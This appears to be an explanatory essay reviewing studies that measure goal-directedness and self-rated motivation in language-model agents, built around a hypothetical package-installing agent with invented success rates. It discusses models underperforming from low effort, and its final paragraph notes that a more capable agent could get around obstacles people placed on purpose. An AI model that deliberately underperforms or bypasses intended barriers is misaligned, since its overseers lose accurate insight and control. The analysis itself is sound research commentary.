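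Everitt and colleagues also tried models that reason at length before answering, but left them out because they often made up the simulated environment's responses. Such models have since become much more common, so the results may not apply to many current agents.

### Goals beyond reach, and goals that are hard to pin down

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises attempts to measure goal-directedness, mainly a measure that Matt MacDermott and others proposed in 2024. Under that measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour matches what we would predict if it were pursuing the goal as well as it could. A hen that keeps running at a wire fence to reach grain on the other side would score poorly, because the best way to get the grain is to go round.

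Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this gives strange results when a goal is out of reach. They imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse searching for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering about. The same problem arises with a stone that "craves" cheese, because it can't move. MacDermott and his co-authors had already shown that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a score of zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, since no behaviour could score higher in that maze.

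They accept that the method of Everitt and colleagues could in theory avoid these problems, since it accounts for what the system is able to do. But the formula divides by the difference between full-use and random performance. If a model can do no better than chance even when it uses all its abilities, that difference is zero and the result is undefined. If the difference is small, the result is very unstable. With random performance at 12 and full-use performance at 12.2, a model that scores 12.1 has a goal-directedness of 0.5. An error of only 0.1 in its score would change that to 0 or 1.

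In the package example, this would happen if no other server had a copy. No agent could then install the package, so the failure would not be evidence of how hard the agent had tried.

Rajcic and Søgaard's second objection is that the goal is often unclear. A mouse that goes for cheese might want this particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and its behaviour in one maze fits all three. Likewise, the package agent's goal could have been to install the package, to install it from the approved server, or to get the user's program running. An agent that stops when the server fails would score poorly on the first goal but could score 1 on the second.

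They also argue that measurement becomes impractical when several agents respond to one another, because each agent's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Looking inside the system may not help either. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to identify a network's task from its internal numbers. The program did no better than chance. The networks were much simpler than a language model, so the result is weak evidence about what researchers could find inside one.

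Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score depends on how researchers describe the goal and the agent. They still think such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions. This seems right, and one of the main results of Everitt and colleagues, that every model took fewer measurements in a larger task, largely holds whatever one calls the cause.

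### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate their motivation for more than 1,300 tasks from 0 to 100. They don't claim that the ratings reflect any inner experience. The ratings were fairly consistent when the researchers repeated the question, with an average correlation of 0.88. The models tended to give coding tasks high ratings and gave low ones to tasks such as counting to a billion.

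Models that gave a task a higher rating also tended to do it better, as graded by another language model. The correlations with overall performance were between 0.33 and 0.41, so the ratings account for roughly 11% to 17% of the variation in performance. When models had to choose between two tasks, they tended to choose the one they had rated higher in a separate session.

These ratings do not separate motivation from ability. Nahum and colleagues found two factors underlying them. "Want" combined interest, challenge and value, and "able" combined a feeling of mastery with a lack of fear. Both predicted the overall motivation rating, and the two were strongly correlated (0.66). The tasks also included some that a language model cannot do, such as physical actions. A model may therefore rate a task low because it can't do it, and then do it badly for the same reason.

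The researchers also tried to raise or lower motivation by adding sentences to the tasks. Discouraging sentences reliably reduced both effort and performance. Encouraging ones raised the ratings, but their effect on performance varied from model to model. One explanation is that the models were already using most of their ability, which left them more room to get worse than to improve. Another is that the discouraging sentences worked as instructions. One of them included the words "no point in trying hard", and a model that follows instructions might respond by trying less.

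Nahum and colleagues hypothesize that some apparent limits on what models can do may come from too little effort rather than a lack of ability. Their experiments can't confirm this because the study did not measure ability separately. Everitt and colleagues did measure it, and their results provide some support for the hypothesis. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, although the one by Nahum and colleagues appeared in March 2026.

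### Applying the measure to the package agent

The same method could show how much of the package agent's failure comes from missing ability. Suppose that an experimenter tests two agents many times on the separate steps and then on the whole task, with these invented results:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises that the server has closed | 90% | 30% |
| Names another source that works | 80% | 40% |
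| Installs the package from a given address | 95% | 95% |
| Expected success with full use of these abilities | 68% | 11% |
| Actual success on the whole task | 20% | 10% |
| Goal-directedness | 0.29 | 0.88 |

The expected success rate is the product of the three steps' separate rates, assuming that success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on the next. An agent that types random commands would almost never install the package, so random performance is effectively zero.

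Agent 1 fails 80% of the time, mostly when it could have succeeded. If the experimenter has told it that any official copy will do, a likely explanation is that it pursued the goal only weakly. Agent 2 fails even more often, but nearly always because it lacks some ability. Its failures are weak evidence that it lacked the goal, just as a failed detour hardly changed the odds in the earlier calculation when only 20% of the subjects were able.

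Doubt about an agent's ability is not evidence that it has the goal, either. A third agent that cannot do any of the three steps would fail whether or not it was pursuing the task, so its failure should not change the observer's opinion. The observer needs other evidence, such as the agent trying several other addresses, even if all of them are wrong, or returning to the installation after finishing the rest of the work. A statement by the agent that it is determined to succeed would be weaker evidence, because the ratings that Nahum and colleagues collected were only moderately related to what the models did.

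The difference between inability and lack of motivation matters most when a developer replaces the model inside an agent with a more capable one. If the old agent was trying to complete its task but couldn't find a way around a dead server, the new one may get around other obstacles under the same instructions, including some that people put there on purpose. A developer who had blamed the old agent's failures on a lack of motivation would not expect this. But the new agent's success wouldn't prove that the old one had been trying, because the two models may also differ in how hard they pursue a task.
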